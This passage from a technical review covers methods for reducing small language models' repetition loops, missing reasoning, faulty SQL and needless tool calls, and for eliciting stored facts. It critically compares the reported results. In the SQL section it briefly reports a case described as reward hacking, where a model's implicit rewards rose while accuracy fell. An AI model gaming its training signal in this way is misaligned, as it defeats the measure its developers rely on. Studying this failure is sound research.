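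The loss raises the chosen tokens relative to the rejected one and penalises other changes, which it measures in logits rather than probabilities. Suppose the rejected token has a probability of 60%, the chosen tokens 20% together, and all other tokens 20%. Lowering the rejected token's logit by 1.1 brings each group to about 33%, so the unrelated tokens become more probable although their logits have not moved. A penalty on probabilities would discourage this side effect, but a penalty on logits does not. Antidoom also penalises departures from the original logits more heavily for unrelated tokens than for the chosen and rejected ones.

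Training normally takes one pass through about 20,000 examples, using high-rank LoRA matrices. It stops early, once the chosen tokens are more likely than the rejected token in 35% of the examples, because the aim is to make the rejected token less likely without banning it. Liquid AI found that stopping at this point typically cut loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%. Longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops.

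For the early LFM2.5-2.6B model, the loop rate on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. For Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding, it fell from 22.9% to 1%, though users probably see fewer loops even before this training at the higher temperatures that Qwen recommends. Generating the data for the LFM model took about an hour on eight data-centre GPUs, and training took one to two hours on one GPU.

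Benchmark scores also rose, which Liquid AI attributes entirely to the reduction in loops, because the training data contains no new maths or code. Scores improved most at low temperatures, where loops had been most common, and after training both models did worse near a temperature of 1. This pattern supports Liquid AI's explanation and suggests that high temperatures had helped these models mainly by breaking loops.

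Even after a well-timed round of training stops one token from starting loops, other tokens may start them elsewhere, so Liquid AI recommends collecting fresh loops and training again. The post doesn't include a run of ordinary DPO on the same models, so its 1.4% can't be compared directly with the 4.32% that DPO reached on a different model with different prompts.

### Remedies at decoding time

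An engineer can also adjust how the software picks tokens without changing the weights, most commonly by penalising tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from those tokens' logits, a frequency penalty subtracts more each time a token recurs, and a repetition penalty scales the logits down.

Wang and colleagues found that a presence penalty of 1.2 removed all loops from 30 business-rule cases, 9 of which had looped without it. At 2.0, human ratings of the output fell by 5%. The penalty did not work for method lists or flowchart code, possibly because code has to reuse the same tokens.

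Stronger repetition penalties can break other tasks. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma 4 model, E4B, to write a Rust program. With a penalty of 1.30, 22 of 30 attempts ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax. The penalty had made a valid command improbable, and the model wrote a similar one that does not exist. The penalty also changed the stock refusal "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". A penalty of 1.15 left the code intact and still reduced looping in several cases.

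#### A penalty on continuing a copied passage

DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", penalises a token only if it would extend a passage that the model is already copying. Suppose the last $n$ tokens match an earlier passage, and a candidate token is the one that came next there. If $n$ is at least a threshold $L$, the sampler changes the candidate's logit to

$$z' = z - \lambda\,\beta^{\,n-L}$$

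Here β is the base of the exponential, not the β in DPO. With λ = 1, β = 2 and L = 2, a match of two tokens lowers the next token's logit by 1, and a match of five lowers it by 8, which divides the token's odds by about 3,000. Matching stops at line breaks, colons and similar marks so the model can reuse speaker names and list formatting.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) compared DRY with other methods on 16,566 outputs from three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It measured how often a new token continued a copied span of at least four tokens, and how long the output stayed free of loops.

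| Method | Steps that continue a copied span | Loop-free length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 100 |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% | 99 |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | 135 |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 137 |
| DRY | 6.5% | 107 |
| Ban on repeated spans | 4.3% | 102 |

DRY cut copying by 47%. Random changes to the logits, applied equally often, had almost no effect, so the reduction came from DRY's matching. A complete ban on repeated spans cut copying further, but it lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's scores in both general knowledge and arithmetic by at least ten percentage points. DRY did not measurably lower those scores. In a blind comparison of 600 pairs of outputs, people preferred DRY's output for avoiding loops in 48% of cases and the untreated output in 7%.

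The 47% figure makes the results look more one-sided than they are. A plain repetition penalty kept outputs free of loops for longer. The main measure also counts wanted repetition as a fault. On prompts that called for refrains or repeated names, DRY also cut copying by about half, and some of that copying was presumably correct.

#### Keeping several candidate answers

*Beam search* keeps several partial answers at once, extending each at every step and retaining those with the highest total probability. Wang and colleagues kept five. Looping fell from 17 of 22 runs without beam search to none of 20 with it, and the average time fell from 91.9 to 27.8 minutes.

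The result depended on a setting called early stopping, which ends the search as soon as five answers are complete. Without it, 6 of 10 runs still looped. Repeated tokens have very high probabilities, so a loop can keep a good total score for as long as the search continues. Pipis and colleagues cite earlier work in which beam search produced repetitive text, and the success may not carry over to long, open-ended answers.

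Beam search with five candidates needs about five times the memory for stored context. The extra time is less clear, because Wang and colleagues give 27.8 minutes in one place and 33.2 in another for what seems to be the same configuration. DPO took them 15 to 18 GPU-hours for each kind of output but added no computation to later answers.

### Editing a few neurons

Lazaridis and colleagues changed weights without training. Gemma 4 models often loop when a user asks for a long list of facts. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, looped in 7 of 8 attempts. In one of those 7, it got most of the first 47 entries right, then wrote "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88.

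The researchers looked for neurons whose activity made the repeated token more probable, then tested edits to the strongest candidates. In E2B, reversing the output of one neuron stopped the loops on the prompts used for the search. The final version also changed a second neuron to limit a loss on benchmarks. E4B needed edits to three neurons, and the 31-billion-parameter model needed edits to 1,062. In a model built from many specialised subnetworks, they disabled three subnetworks instead of editing neurons.

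On prompts and random seeds not used in the search, the selected edits reduced loops across the four models from 46 of 384 outputs to 12, with no detectable loss on general benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from E4B and the 31-billion-parameter model. For E2B in reasoning mode, and for the model with subnetworks, the selected edits were not clearly better than random edits of the same size. The search was also unstable, since in E4B, lists of the 100 most important neurons from different loops on the same prompt shared only about 10% of their entries. Editing these neurons can therefore help in particular models, but it is not a general fix for repetition.

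An edited model can stop looping and still give a wrong list of constellations, because the edit doesn't add their names to what the model has learned. At higher length limits, the edits still worked in the two smaller models, but the two larger ones began to use thousands of tokens revisiting and rewording a single fact they could not settle. A sampler such as DRY would miss much of this repetition because it matches exact wording. Lazaridis and colleagues suspect that the models' knowledge of the facts is too imprecise, but their experiments do not establish the cause.

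## Which other output errors can it correct?

Small models also skip required steps, write faulty database queries and call tools they do not need, often on tasks they can do. Researchers have tried DPO on all three faults. In each case they took both answers in each preference pair from the model's own samples, so the model already gave the better answer some of the time and training had to make it more common.

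### Missing reasoning

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two Qwen3 models adapted to Cantonese. The models are meant to write their reasoning in a marked block before each answer, but after supervised fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model often left the block empty. When the researchers sampled four answers to each of 60,850 prompts, 64.5% contained no reasoning.

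The fault came from the training data. Qwen3-8B can also answer without reasoning, and to preserve that mode the team had removed the reasoning from a quarter of the examples. Those examples still contained an empty reasoning block for the model to imitate. The two tokens that open and close the block are very easy to predict, so the model learned to produce an empty block even where reasoning would have helped. Sometimes it reasoned in the answer instead, as on a question about selling eggs, where it left the block empty and then worked through the sum correctly.

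The preference pairs came from the same samples. A judge model scored all four responses to each prompt, and the team ranked them by combining these scores with the language of the reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and final answer. The team used the best response as the chosen one and the worst as the rejected one, but only if the best also had the longer final answer. This produced 12,204 pairs. In 88.1% of them, only one of the two responses contained reasoning.

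DPO took 14 GPU-hours, compared with 47 for the supervised stage. After training on 1,600 pairs, the model ordered 98.5% of held-out pairs correctly, and the rest of the pass added only 0.7 points. The chosen answers had positive implicit rewards and the rejected ones had negative rewards, so there was no sign of likelihood displacement.

Cheng and colleagues checked the repair on eight prompts. The reasoning block was empty for six of them before DPO and for none afterwards. This improvement is unlikely to be chance, but with only eight prompts, the true failure rate after DPO could still be as high as about 30%. Their benchmark of Hong Kong and general knowledge is a larger but less direct test.

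| Subject | Before SFT | After SFT | After DPO | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, in English | 80.0 | 64.2 | 69.2 | 31% |
| CantoMMLU | 77.0 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 27% |
| Academic and professional | 82.4 | 54.0 | 71.4 | 61% |
| Cultural | 66.7 | 47.6 | 59.5 | 62% |
| Linguistic | 41.5 | 23.0 | 34.0 | 59% |
| Average | 69.5 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 50% |

DPO left the average 10.3 points below its earlier level. Some of that gap may come from a scoring problem that DPO made worse. The model is supposed to reply with only the letter of its answer, and the scoring program looks for that letter at the start. The share of replies that were a bare letter fell from 99% before fine-tuning to 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO, though it is unclear which of the two model sizes these figures describe. The rule for building pairs explains the drop, because every chosen answer had to be longer than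 its rejected partner and the score did not reward following instructions.

A later stage of reinforcement learning, which gave no reward to any answer without reasoning, raised the average to 62.8. It took 441 GPU-hours.

Before DPO, about a third of the sampled answers contained reasoning, so the model was clearly able to produce it. Half of the samples came from prompts with an added request for an extremely detailed answer, which made the reasoning less complete. The judge rated its completeness at 1.7 out of 5 with the request and 3.0 without it. The failure rate under ordinary prompts was therefore probably below 64.5%. No one tried a prompt that asked for the reasoning block itself.

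The obvious alternative was to repair the supervised data. When a user switches reasoning off, Qwen's own software puts the empty block into the prompt, so the model never has to produce it. Training examples with the block in the prompt would probably have avoided the problem, but the team lacked the resources to retrain. Further SFT on the 12,204 chosen answers might also have worked, and would have made a useful comparison with DPO.

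### Database queries, with and without reasoning

Text-to-SQL systems translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on Bird, a benchmark with 1,534 test questions about large databases. The prompt lists the relevant tables and columns. A query counts as correct if it returns the same records as the reference query.

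The researchers fine-tuned one version of each model on questions and correct queries alone, and another on written solutions in which GPT-4o-mini, given the correct query, explained the steps leading to it. Each tuned model then produced 16 answers to every training question. The researchers ran the queries and paired one correct answer with one incorrect answer to the same question.

Without written reasoning, DPO made six of the ten models worse under greedy decoding, and the changes ranged from −1.3 to +0.8 percentage points. With reasoning, all ten improved, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57.4% to 61.9%. Supervised training on queries alone had already brought this model to 58.8%, so reasoning and DPO together added 3.1 points.

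The written solutions did not have to be good. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote them instead of GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.9% after SFT, but DPO raised it to 59.1%. Most of that 18-point gain recovered what the poor solutions had lost, since the result is barely above the 58.8% from queries alone.

Without reasoning, the model failed in a way that Liu and colleagues describe as reward hacking. The implicit rewards of its own answers kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall. Some of its queries switched into Chinese halfway through, although the training data contained no Chinese, and others repeated a single word. The share of queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6% without reasoning, but fell from 7.6% to 5.1% with it.

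Likelihood displacement would fit this pattern, because a correct query and an incorrect one can differ by a single column name. The written solutions averaged 404 tokens, compared with 44 for the queries, so a correct solution and an incorrect one have more room to differ. But this remains a guess, because Liu and colleagues did not track the probabilities of the chosen answers.

#### Which errors did DPO fix?

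The table groups Qwen2.5-7B's errors by type. It lists how many errors from before DPO were corrected, and how many questions the model got right before DPO but wrong afterwards.

| Error | Corrected, queries only | Corrected, with reasoning | New, queries only | New, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or duplicate values ignored | 3 of 31 (10%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 0 | 4 |
| Tables joined on the wrong key | 12 of 77 (16%) | 18 of 56 (32%) | 5 | 6 |
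| Dates handled wrongly | 6 of 26 (23%) | 7 of 23 (30%) | 3 | 3 |
| Invented table or column (hallucination) | 14 of 59 (24%) | 28 of 102 (27%) | 7 | 19 |
| Condition missing or misread | 10 of 60 (17%) | 16 of 69 (23%) | 6 | 3 |
| Value written in the wrong form | 1 of 22 (5%) | 4 of 19 (21%) | 2 | 1 |
| Extra or missing information | 4 of 34 (12%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong grouping or totals | 5 of 75 (7%) | 12 of 66 (18%) | 10 | 9 |
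| Wrong formula | 6 of 45 (13%) | 8 of 44 (18%) | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong column | 7 of 68 (10%) | 10 of 62 (16%) | 5 | 7 |
| Wrong or missing table | 12 of 92 (13%) | 11 of 69 (16%) | 9 | 5 |
| Unusual operation needed | 1 of 18 (6%) | 3 of 24 (13%) | 1 | 5 |
| Invalid syntax | 2 of 14 (14%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 2 | 2 |
| Four rarer types | 3 of 22 (14%) | 9 of 29 (31%) | 4 | 2 |
| All errors | 86 of 643 (13%) | 145 of 634 (23%) | 62 | 75 |

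With reasoning, DPO corrected 145 wrong answers and made 75 correct ones wrong, which accounts for the gain of 4.5 points. It worked best on oversights, such as counting a table's rows when one molecule fills several of them. Joins also improved, probably because writing out the steps makes it easier to see that two tables connect only through a third. Many of the error groups are too small to rank reliably.

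Hallucinations were the largest group of new errors. Before DPO, written reasoning had increased them to 102 cases, compared with 59 for the model trained on queries alone. DPO then corrected 28 and introduced 19, a net reduction of only nine.

The counts for the model without reasoning are harder to trust. They imply a gain of 24 questions, or 1.6 points, but Liu and colleagues report a gain of 0.2 points. The counts may come from a different checkpoint.

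#### Were the right queries already there?

The method could use only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B with reasoning, that left 1,546 pairs from 9,428 training questions.

Majority voting can also find the right answers among the samples without DPO. Liu and colleagues drew 16 answers from the supervised model, ran the queries and kept the most common result. This scored 63.0%, compared with 61.9% for a single greedy answer after DPO. Voting after DPO scored 64.9%. DPO therefore gave most of the benefit of voting with one answer instead of 16, and still improved the score slightly when combined with voting.

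Prompting was a poor substitute, as Qwen2.5-7B without fine-tuning reached at most 47.6%, even with three worked examples in the prompt. More passes of the same SFT would probably not have helped either, since Liu and colleagues trained for four passes and kept the best version. They chose that version using the Bird test questions, which makes the supervised scores slightly too favourable. They did not try SFT on the model's own correct answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on the incorrect ones.

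### What constrained decoding can guarantee

Grammar-constrained decoding blocks every token that would break formal rules, such as the syntax of SQL. This guarantees that a query has valid syntax if the model finishes it before the length limit, but its content can still be wrong.

In the SQL experiment, enforcing valid syntax would have fixed very few errors, because only 15 of the 634 errors (2.4%) in the model with reasoning were syntax errors. Stricter rules could also block any table or column that the database does not contain. Syntax errors and nonexistent names together account for 117 errors, or 18%, but many of those queries would still be wrong after the model was forced to pick a real column. The rules would also have to track which column belongs to which table. In one hallucination, the query tried to select a school's county from a table of test scores, but the county column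 was in another table.

Blocking tokens one at a time also distorts the distribution. Suppose a model starts 90% of its queries with one opening and 10% with another. Only a tenth of the queries with the common opening are valid, while all those with the rare opening are. Among the valid queries generated without constraints, 47% have the common opening and 53% the rare one. Constrained decoding still uses the common opening 90% of the time, because the rules allow both, and then forces the rest of the query into a valid form that may have low probability under the model.

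DPO has a better target in this case. If all valid answers have the same reward and all invalid ones have a lower reward, the optimum keeps the reference model's proportions among the valid answers. One-sided labels do no harm, because the goal is to give invalid answers zero probability. Training can still miss this optimum, as it did with the queries in Chinese, and it never guarantees valid answers. A program that must parse every answer therefore still needs constrained decoding, or at least a validity check and a retry.

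### Needless tool calls

Some models can use outside software, such as a Python interpreter, to solve part of a problem. Each call takes time and adds text for the model to process. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found that models often call the interpreter for problems they can solve without it. Their results for Qwen3-8B on the school arithmetic set GSM8K work out at about 96% correct without the tool and 95% with it.

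The researchers built preference pairs by sampling many solutions to GSM8K training questions. Each pair contained two solutions to the same question, a chosen one with at most one tool call and a rejected one with many. The samples therefore already included solutions with few tool calls. They trained for one pass with β set to 0.05.

On a mixture of school arithmetic and AIME contest problems, DPO cut Qwen3-8B's calls by 22.7%, and accuracy rose by about one point. The 82.8% reduction in the paper's abstract is for a 32-billion-parameter model. The results for the separate tests are less favourable to DPO.

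| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calls per question before | Calls per question after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 89.6% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 33.3% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 33.3% | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Zeng and colleagues write that their method improves accuracy and reduces tool use on these three tests. For Qwen3-8B, it did both only on GSM8K. Accuracy fell by ten points on AIME 2024, and tool calls increased on AIME 2025. Each AIME contest has just 30 questions, so the model answered three fewer correctly on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025. The plain average of the three accuracy scores stayed at 52%.

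On GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, the starting accuracy of 86.1% is well below the 95% that the same model reached with the interpreter in the paper's first experiment, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, withholding the interpreter would beat DPO, with 96% accuracy and no calls.

That would not work for harder problems. On AIME questions that Qwen3-8B usually failed without the tool, access to it raised accuracy from 10% to 17%. Part of this rise is probably a selection effect, because questions picked for their low scores tend to score higher on a second attempt. A fixed limit on calls has a similar drawback, because constrained decoding can enforce the limit and keep each call valid but can't separate necessary calls from unnecessary ones.

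Prompts have the same difficulty. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested tool use in 18 task environments and found that prompts discouraging unnecessary calls also suppressed necessary ones. Asking the model to consider first whether it needed a tool reduced accuracy too much on hard tasks. Their method, Probe&Prefill, reduced calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The best of the simpler methods cut calls by only 4.2% at a similar accuracy.

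Zeng and colleagues did not compare DPO with a prompt or with SFT on the economical solutions. They did try reinforcement learning with a small penalty for each tool call, on a 7-billion-parameter model that earlier reinforcement learning had taught to use tools heavily. Its calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per question, while its average accuracy was about one point lower than with a reward for correct answers alone. The reduction was larger than DPO achieved with Qwen3-8B, but the 7-billion-parameter model had far more calls to remove.

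### DPO and the alternatives

None of these projects used DPO to stop models wrapping JSON in code fences. Rewriting the prompt almost completely fixed this error in Gemma 2 9B, so a prompt change is worth trying first. In the table, "untested" means nobody compared the alternative with DPO in these experiments.

| Error | What DPO did | Cheaper alternative | Side effects of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
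| Missing reasoning | Empty blocks fell from 6 of 8 prompts to none; half of the lost benchmark score returned | Correct the supervised data (untested) | Longer answers that ignored a format instruction |
| Wrong SQL, queries only | Changed accuracy by −1.3 to +0.8 points | Keep the supervised model | Many more queries that would not run |
| Wrong SQL, with reasoning | Raised accuracy by 0.8 to 4.5 points | Majority vote: no training, but 16 times the generation | 75 new errors for 145 corrected in Qwen2.5-7B |
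| Invalid SQL syntax | Corrected 2 of 15 | Constrained decoding (untested) | 2 new errors |
| Invented table or column | Corrected 28 of 102 | Constrained decoding with the database's own names (untested) | 19 new errors |
| Needless tool calls | Cut calls by 23% in Qwen3-8B | Withhold the tool on easy tasks, or use Probe&Prefill (untested against DPO) | Possible loss of accuracy on contest problems |
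| JSON in code fences | No test | Better prompt | Unknown |

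## Can it bring out knowledge that the model holds but fails to use?

In the SQL and tool-use experiments, the better answer was already among the model's own samples. When a model gets a fact wrong, the cause is harder to diagnose, because the model may have stored the right fact but struggle to recall it, or may not have stored it at all. Preference training can improve recall only of stored facts, so any gain on missing ones has to come from the training answers themselves.

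One variant of DPO brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 98% accuracy on facts it had recently been taught, but the training answers contained the facts being tested. Ordinary DPO raised accuracy by about one percentage point on facts that were not in the preference pairs.

### Tests for stored facts

The simplest test of whether a model knows a fact is to ask it the same question several times. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, used this test to separate factual errors where the model lacks the knowledge from those where it has it. They put each question to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters under a neutral prompt, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if none was, and set aside the rest.

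They then repeated the known questions under altered prompts. The mildest only asked for accurate answers, and the harshest began with three wrong answers to other questions. The models got 4% to 24% of the known facts wrong under these prompts. An extra instruction to be factual corrected 9% to 51% of these errors, but only 1% to 3% of the errors on facts the models lacked. This was early evidence that the two kinds of error need different remedies. But a model that has just given six right answers has only a mild recall problem, and by the definitions used here all of these errors were also decoding errors.

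Six samples can easily miss a stored fact. If the right answer has a probability of 10%, six independent samples will all miss it 53% of the time. If the probability is 1%, even 128 samples will miss it 28% of the time. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) looked at questions that models had answered wrongly in all 128 samples. After reinforcement learning on other facts, the models answered 6% to 13% of these questions correctly. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, but the result is a good reason not to treat 128 wrong answers as proof that a model lacks the fact.

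Rewording the question can reveal more of what a model knows than drawing further samples. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught a 410-million-parameter Pythia model the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." The model completed that sentence correctly for 99.5% of the countries they tested, but never gave the right capital after "- Capital of X:". Training four times as long did not help. In a related experiment, replacing the colon at the end of the list item with "is" restored most of the answers.

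Reversed questions can also expose knowledge that a model holds but fails to use. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise an answer that it does not produce. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after supervised fine-tuning on a specialised subject, exact-match scores on TriviaQA, a trivia set that tests open recall, fell from 65.0 to 44.0, while scores on two multiple-choice exams held steady. This comparison is only suggestive, because the exams cover different facts from TriviaQA and exact matching can penalise a right answer in a new format. Guessing alone also scores 25% on questions with four options.

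A newer test supplies only the first token of the answer, such as "Noel" for "Noel Gallagher", and lets the model continue. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) compares this with wrong first tokens of the same type and similar probability, to check that the cue works because it is correct. Extra reasoning before the answer can also bring out a stored fact, though the model may instead work out an answer it never stored.

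### How much small models store but cannot recall

Calderon and colleagues combined several of these tests in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, published in February 2026. To test storage, they gave each model a Wikipedia paragraph cut off just before the answer, or the same text followed by a question. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and counted a fact as stored if more than half were correct on either task. They counted it as recalled if the model met the same threshold on each of four questions asked without the paragraph, with two differently worded questions in each direction.

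The strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without extra reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because storage requires only one success while recall requires four. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse, but only 65% on all four questions. The difficulty with reversed questions disappeared in multiple choice, so the models could often recognise answers they failed to generate.

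Rewording made no significant difference in these tests, unlike in the experiment with invented capitals. A likely reason is that pretraining presents many facts in several forms, whereas Jang and colleagues taught each capital in only one form.

The results for Google's Gemma 3 family show how the problem changes with model size. All columns except the last give percentages of all the facts tested.

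| Model size | Stored | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Stored but not recalled | Share of stored facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 6% |
| 4 billion | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 24% |
| 12 billion | 63.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 37% |
| 27 billion | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 47% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more but does not necessarily recall better. But in the last column, the share of stored facts that Gemma recalled directly rose from 6% to 47%, which suggests that larger models do recall better. Recall failures stayed common because the larger models had far more stored facts to recall.

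If training made recall perfect, the 4-billion-parameter model would go from recalling 10% of these facts to 43%, but the 1-billion-parameter model from 1% to only 14%.

Extra reasoning also helps small models less. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. Gemma, which was only prompted to think step by step, recovered 11% at 4 billion parameters and 21% at 27 billion. The prompt made Gemma more likely to be right on at least one of eight attempts but less likely to be right on nearly all of them, so the prompt is more useful for finding stored facts than for answering reliably.

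### When the rejected answers are right

*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) treats storage and recall as separate stages of training. The first stage is continued pretraining on synthetic text that restates new facts in many ways. The second trains the model on preference pairs in which a reference answer is chosen and the model's own answer is rejected.

This works badly if the first stage has gone well, because many of the model's own answers are then correct. In one experiment, a judge model rated about two thirds of the rejected answers as consistent with the source. In one pair, about a story of the last man on Earth, both answers include the correct detail that he finds the Chrysler Building hollow without people. The chosen answer has 76 words and the rejected one has 116. Standard DPO lowers the probability of the longer answer, including its correct content.

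DPO learns any feature that differs on average between chosen and rejected answers, whether or not it relates to quality. For example, style accounted for more than half of the improvement from the sparse-feature adapter described earlier. Earlier work by Moya and colleagues traced the effect to the first gradient step and proposed adding *ties*, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in style and are labelled at random. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects the most useful ties from a fixed pool when the training budget is limited. Randomly labelled ties add no average preference for a style, but they only weaken the preference in the other pairs and do not remove it.

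#### Inverting the pairs

Yamamoto and Kawahara use the ties already present in their data. If the rejected answer is factually wrong, they train on the pair as usual. If it is right, they swap the labels, so training favours the model's own answer. Let $u$ be the implicit reward of the reference answer minus that of the model's answer, and let $p$ be the share of pairs in which the model's answer is wrong. The loss on a pair is

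$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(u) & \text{if the model's answer is wrong} \\[4pt] -\dfrac{p}{1-p}\,\log \sigma(-u) & \text{if it is right} \end{cases}$$

The paper illustrates the weight with five pairs. In two of them the model's answer is wrong, and in the other three it differs from the reference only in style. Each pair pushes the model one unit toward the reference style, and the two with wrong answers also push it one unit toward the right facts. $p$ is therefore 2/5, and the weight is 2/3.

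| Treatment of the three style-only pairs | Total push toward the right facts | Total push toward the reference style |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, as in standard DPO | 2 | 5 |
| Removed | 2 | 2 |
| Inverted at full weight | 2 | −1 |
| Inverted with a weight of 2/3 | 2 | 0 |

Removing the style-only pairs is not enough, because the other two also differ in style. The weight makes the two groups cancel for any value of $p$ if the difference in style is the same in every pair.

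The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, when every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5. Suppose the model has learned to order the two factual pairs correctly with 90% confidence, while the inverted pairs are unchanged. The factual pairs then push toward the reference style with a total strength of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, while the inverted pairs push toward the model's own style with 3 × 2/3 × 0.5 = 1. As training continues, it can increasingly favour the model's own style, which was usually the longer one in these experiments.

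The training loss also gives more weight to pairs on which the judge was confident. It adds a penalty if the probability of a correct answer from the model falls below its reference value. Half of the training data consisted of ordinary preference pairs, to preserve general abilities.

#### Questions about stories

The first test used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about 265 articles. This raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 56.2% when it answered without seeing the articles. They then built 52,582 preference pairs from new questions about the same articles. The table gives accuracy at the best point in training and at the end, for one run of each method.

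| Preference training | Best | End |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | – |
| Standard DPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| Standard DPO, learning rate 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.5% | 56.3% |
| Standard DPO, best result after removing pairs with a correct rejected answer | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| IPO | 55.7% | 46.0% |
| SamPO | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 58.0% |

SamPO is a version of DPO that counts the same number of tokens from both answers, so length cannot affect the reward directly. It did better than standard DPO, which suggests that length was part of the problem.

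Style-debiased DPO's lead is less secure than it looks in the table. Over three runs, its best results averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, but its final results averaged 56.8%. That final average is 0.6 points above the model without preference training and below SamPO's single run. The best results were also selected using the test questions, which favours a method whose accuracy rises and then falls.

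The scoring also leaves out answers in an unreadable format. These made up 4.6% of the answers before preference training and 6.9% at the best point afterwards. Counting them as wrong would shrink the gain from 3.0 points to about 1.5.

#### Facts that change over time

The larger gains came on AToKE, a test of facts that were true at different times. One of its 8,819 cases is about the footballer Brian Kidd, who played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and for Arsenal from 1974 to 1976. The model has to name the club he played for during the period given in the question. The table gives average accuracy on questions about old and new facts.

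| Model | Own answers that were wrong | After continued pretraining | Then standard DPO | Or then style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.8% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 73.4% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Standard DPO did the most damage to Qwen, which had the highest share of rejected answers that were correct, and hardly any to Gemma, which had the lowest. This is good evidence that penalising correct answers caused the damage, although each result comes from a single run.

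Most of the loss of general ability came before preference training. Llama 3.1's score on school arithmetic fell from 77.3% to 51.8% during continued pretraining, then to 47.4% after style-debiased DPO.

#### Answers that do not end

Inverting the pairs made the model lose the ability to stop in early runs on QuALITY, where about two thirds of the pairs were inverted. It repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit. The log-probability of an answer normally includes the marker that ends it, so training on an inverted pair lowers both the probability of the reference answer and the probability of stopping after it.

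Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore left the end marker out of both log-probabilities. They also lowered the learning rate and stopped training earlier, which limits how far the model can drift. These changes prevented the complete collapse but not all of the loops. On QuALITY, 2.8% of the answers were runaway outputs at the best point in training and 14% at the end. The average answer grew from 28 words before preference training to 200 at the best point and 382 at the end.

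The problem was worse for Llama on AToKE, where 18.4% of the answers exceeded 1,000 words. In a sample of 300 such answers, 95% of the sentences were repeats, and one answer stated the same fact 113 times. The judge still accepted 98.8% of the long answers because they contained the right fact and did not contradict it. If the long answers counted as failures, Llama's accuracy would fall from 98.2% to about 80%, below the 88.5% it reached without preference training.

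A short length limit would make many of these answers usable, because the correct fact comes near the beginning. Gemma's result does not have this problem, because its answers averaged ten words both before and after preference training.

### Is the gain recall or new learning?

Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that preference training improved access to facts that continued pretraining had already stored. They argue mainly that standard DPO used the same reference answers and brought no gain, so the answers alone cannot explain the improvement. But standard DPO also made correct answers less likely, which could have hidden anything the model learned. Supervised fine-tuning on the same reference answers would be a better control, but they did not report it.

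The model's correct answers, which they also cite as evidence of storage, show that it had stored many facts, but it could already recall those. The improvement has to come largely from questions that the model got wrong, and nobody tested whether it had stored the answers to those questions. On AToKE, Llama's own answer was wrong in about 57,000 pairs. In each of these, training raised the probability of a reference answer that contained the fact.

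Removing the 3.5% of test questions that matched a training question word for word hardly changed the scores, but the remaining questions still covered the same facts as the training pairs in different words. Gemma gained most, although nearly three quarters of its own answers had been wrong. This would be expected if the model were learning from the reference answers, but Gemma also had the most room to improve.

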